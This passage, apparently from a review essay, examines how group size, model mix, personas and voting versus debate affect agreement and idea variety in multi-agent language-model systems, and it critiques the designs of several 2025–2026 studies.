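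The model also matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the standard format, GPT-5.1's groups of experts scored 1.66, while DeepSeek's score is given as 3.09 in one appendix and 2.20 in another. Letting every GPT-5.1 agent read the whole discussion raised its score by 1.16, so changing the model had roughly as large an effect as changing the arrangement.

### When larger groups settle on one answer

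In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler situation in which agents earn points for agreeing. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. All the agents in a game are copies of one model. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to run the games.

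A study of four models and eleven word pairs found that a group can magnify, create or overturn its members' preferences. Copies of Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Initial preferences also did not predict differences between models. All four models began with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

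GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents developed one as the groups got larger. The last column shows the effective number of answers, calculated across the outcomes of separate games.

| Agents | Games that settled on "African" | Effective number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 1.81 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |

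A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one the luck evens out and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents for Llama on "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen on "Black" and "White". A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to a system with a thousand.

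Agents in the same game unsurprisingly agreed, since they earned points for it. Separate large groups also agree with one another, which is the more important result. Of ten groups of three GPT-4o agents, some would almost certainly choose one word and some the other, while ten groups of 1,000 would all choose the same one.

It is unclear how far this applies to brainstorming, where agents get no points for matching. In a conversational version of the game, where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups still showed stronger preferences. Flint and colleagues did not test mixed groups of different models, and they say they can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training on these preferences.

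### Groups of people and matched groups of agents

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, compared model agents with groups of people. They put 748 people into groups of four to discuss a survival exercise called Lost at Sea and elect a leader, whose score on the exercise determined the group's reward. Each person had a matching agent with the same demographic details, and the agents also did the exercise and voted.

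When people could see one another's names and genders, groups of Gemini agents elected the same leader as the human groups 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Groups of Claude agents matched the human choice less often but seemed to choose better leaders, who scored on average 2% below their group's best member, compared with 14.5% in the human groups.

Claude's gap may be small simply because its agents were very alike, since a group whose members perform about equally well can hardly elect a bad leader. In 93% of Claude's groups, at least one man and one person who was not a man tied for the best score, compared with 36% of human groups.

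The study can't show whether discussion widens or narrows the range of ideas models produce, because the agents never exchanged messages. They read the human group's discussion before voting. Qian and colleagues had tried having models write the discussions, but these went in directions that the human ones never did.

### Open and proprietary models in debate

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) had a group of proprietary models and a group of open models each debate ten ethical questions, then grouped the comments by embedding similarity. The open models' comments reached more than 12 clusters, while the proprietary models' stayed within a small, stable number. The open models also changed their opinions more often. The researchers attribute the difference largely to guardrails, the safety restrictions that developers build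 into proprietary models.

The experiment can't support that explanation, because the two groups also differed in who argued contrarian positions. The researchers prompted two models in the open group, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to do this, while a human expert did it in the proprietary group. The two contrarian models could easily have produced additional clusters with their own comments, and might have been better or worse than the human at drawing the other models in.

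The models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could affect how varied or coherent their comments are. The split between open and proprietary models also doesn't closely match differences in guardrails. The researchers counted LLaMA as proprietary, although Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, and the human influenced it more than any other model in that group. A fairer test would use the same contrarians in both groups and compare versions of one open model with and without safety training.

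### Mixed teams

If copies of one model share its mistakes, replacing some of them with a different model should help. Suppose five of the ten agents in the earlier example come from a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's, while r stays at 0.6 among copies of the same model. The effective number of independent opinions then rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Real gains are probably smaller, since models from different developers often give similar answers.

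Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared teams made of copies of one model with teams that mixed models, using the same number of model calls. They used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including maths, logic and medical questions. In some teams, each agent also had a different persona. In the voting experiments, the agents answered separately and the most common answer won.

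The researchers also counted "effective channels", which they describe as independent sources of evidence, by applying the Vendi score formula to the agents' reasoning. The table shows this count and the accuracy for voting teams on ARC, a set of science questions. It also shows the best average accuracy that each kind of team reached at any size.

| Team | Effective channels, ARC | Accuracy, ARC | Best average accuracy |
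|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 1.20 | 81.3% | 65.5% |
| Copies with personas | 1.35 | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% | 71.5% |
| Different models with personas | 1.52 | 87.5% | 76.9% |

Two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. Personas alone increased measured variety more than different models did but barely improved accuracy, so text that looks more varied evidently doesn't always contain more useful evidence.

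The comparison is less favourable to mixed teams than it appears, because the figures for teams of copies are averages over the three models. A mixed team could beat that average and still do worse than 16 copies of the best model, which most developers would use instead. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so their results don't show that mixed teams produce more ideas.

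Chen and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were from groups with one agent each from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a small experiment on five topics, mixing models raised the within-topic Vendi score from 2.20 to 2.94 for the experts from different fields. It had no clear effect for the doctoral students, and they argue that the students' discussions were already as varied as they could be. But in a larger experiment on all 20 topics, mixing raised the students' score from 2.75 to 3.40. The small experiment may have hidden a gain because it used only 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which tends to lower a Vendi score.

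The mixed groups of students also beat groups of GPT-5.1 in the same roles, whose score was 2.87. But the comparisons don't include three copies of Claude or of GPT-4o, which might have done as well as the mixed groups.

### Discussion or separate samples?

To show that discussion is worth the extra computation, researchers would also have to sample a single model several times separately, using the same total computation. In Chen and colleagues' design, three agents that talk for four rounds and then write a proposal need at least 13 model calls. Calls vary in length, but the same computation would probably produce several separately written proposals, and the paper's comparisons between groups don't test that alternative.

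Yang and colleagues come closer, because their voting agents never saw each other's answers. They compared voting with four rounds of debate. In their persona experiments, voting was on average 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than debate at every team size. Across all four kinds of team, the best scores for voting and debate were within a point of each other. On questions with known answers, then, separate sampling did at least as well as discussion.

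For open-ended ideas, interaction can add variety if agents use what they read to avoid repetition. In the NoveltyBench experiment, GPT-4o avoided repetition in this way when it could see its earlier answers, which suggests that one agent with a memory may be enough. Interaction seems more likely to remove variety when agents follow a leader, earn rewards for agreeing or merge their ideas into one answer.

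How a team chooses its final answer also affects whether its variety is useful. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a diverse team greatly outperformed a team of copies when a judge picked the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. The voting result conflicts with Yang and colleagues' findings, though the tasks differed. A good judge can keep an unusual answer that is the best one but would lose a majority vote. Having a judge pick one answer also beat merging the answers in all 42 tasks. Until someone runs the equal-cost test on ideas, the safer choice for variety is to run separate sessions with different prompts or models and compare their results only after all the sessions have finished.
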